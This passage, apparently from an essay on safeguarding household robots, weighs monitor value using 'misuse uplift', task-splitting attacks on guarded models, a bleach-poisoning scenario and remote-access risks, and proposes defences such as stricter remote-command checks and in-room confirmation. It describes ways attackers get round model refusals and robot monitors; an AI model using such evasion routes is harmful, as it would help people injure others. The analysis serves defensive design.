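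The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, from June 2026, argues for keeping records partly because a sequence may raise no concern on its own. It adds that knowing an order can be traced deters misuse. This should work mainly on people who fear being caught, as Europe's registers of explosives precursors showed.

DNA screening has an advantage over robot monitoring because software can match even a fragment of a dangerous sequence to known threats. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening tools on fragments of AI-altered versions of proteins of concern. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. A robot monitor can't recognize a poisoning from a request for coffee alone, so it must also see the command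 involving bleach.

### When a robot is not worth the trouble

Brown and colleagues measure an attack by its "misuse uplift", the attacker's success rate with a strong, guarded model minus the rate with a weak model that refuses nothing. If the weak model can already do the task, splitting it to get past the strong one is wasted effort. Kothamasu and colleagues tested this by giving all 253 whole tasks to a small model without safety training, which didn't refuse any of them but couldn't complete any either.

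For a household robot, the natural comparison is with what the attacker could do by hand. A housemate who can reach both the bleach and the coffee pot gains almost nothing by using the robot, which may drop the bottle and will keep a record of the commands. Even a housemate who has the robot do the preparation can do the last step by hand in a few seconds, which is probably the easiest evasion for someone already in the house.

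Substitution also limits how much harm a monitor can prevent. In the fleet example, the monitor catches about 347 plans a year. If nine in ten of the people behind them did the same thing by hand, it would prevent only about 35. This would cut the share of harm prevented in the earlier calculation of worthwhile responses by a factor of ten. A human review would be worthwhile only above a probability of 1 in 800, instead of 1 in 8,000. Washing the cup would still be worthwhile above 1 in 90,000, and the bleached cup on the dining table is well above that, at 1 in 18,000.

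A robot is much more useful to an attacker who can't be in the room. Someone abroad could act through a stolen account, and someone with access to many accounts could act in hundreds of homes at once. A robot could also do a job that the attacker isn't strong enough for, or let the attacker be seen elsewhere when the harm happens. Forcing these attackers to act in person removes most of the robot's advantage, exposes them to witnesses and leaves physical evidence.

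A robot maker could apply stricter checks to commands from outside the home, especially from new accounts, and look for the same unusual step in many homes. Before a dangerous step, the robot could ask someone in the room to confirm it. This would be a small nuisance for most families, but a larger one for a daughter who runs her father's robot from another city because he has dementia. He may not be able to answer the robot's question, and she can't come over to do the task herself.
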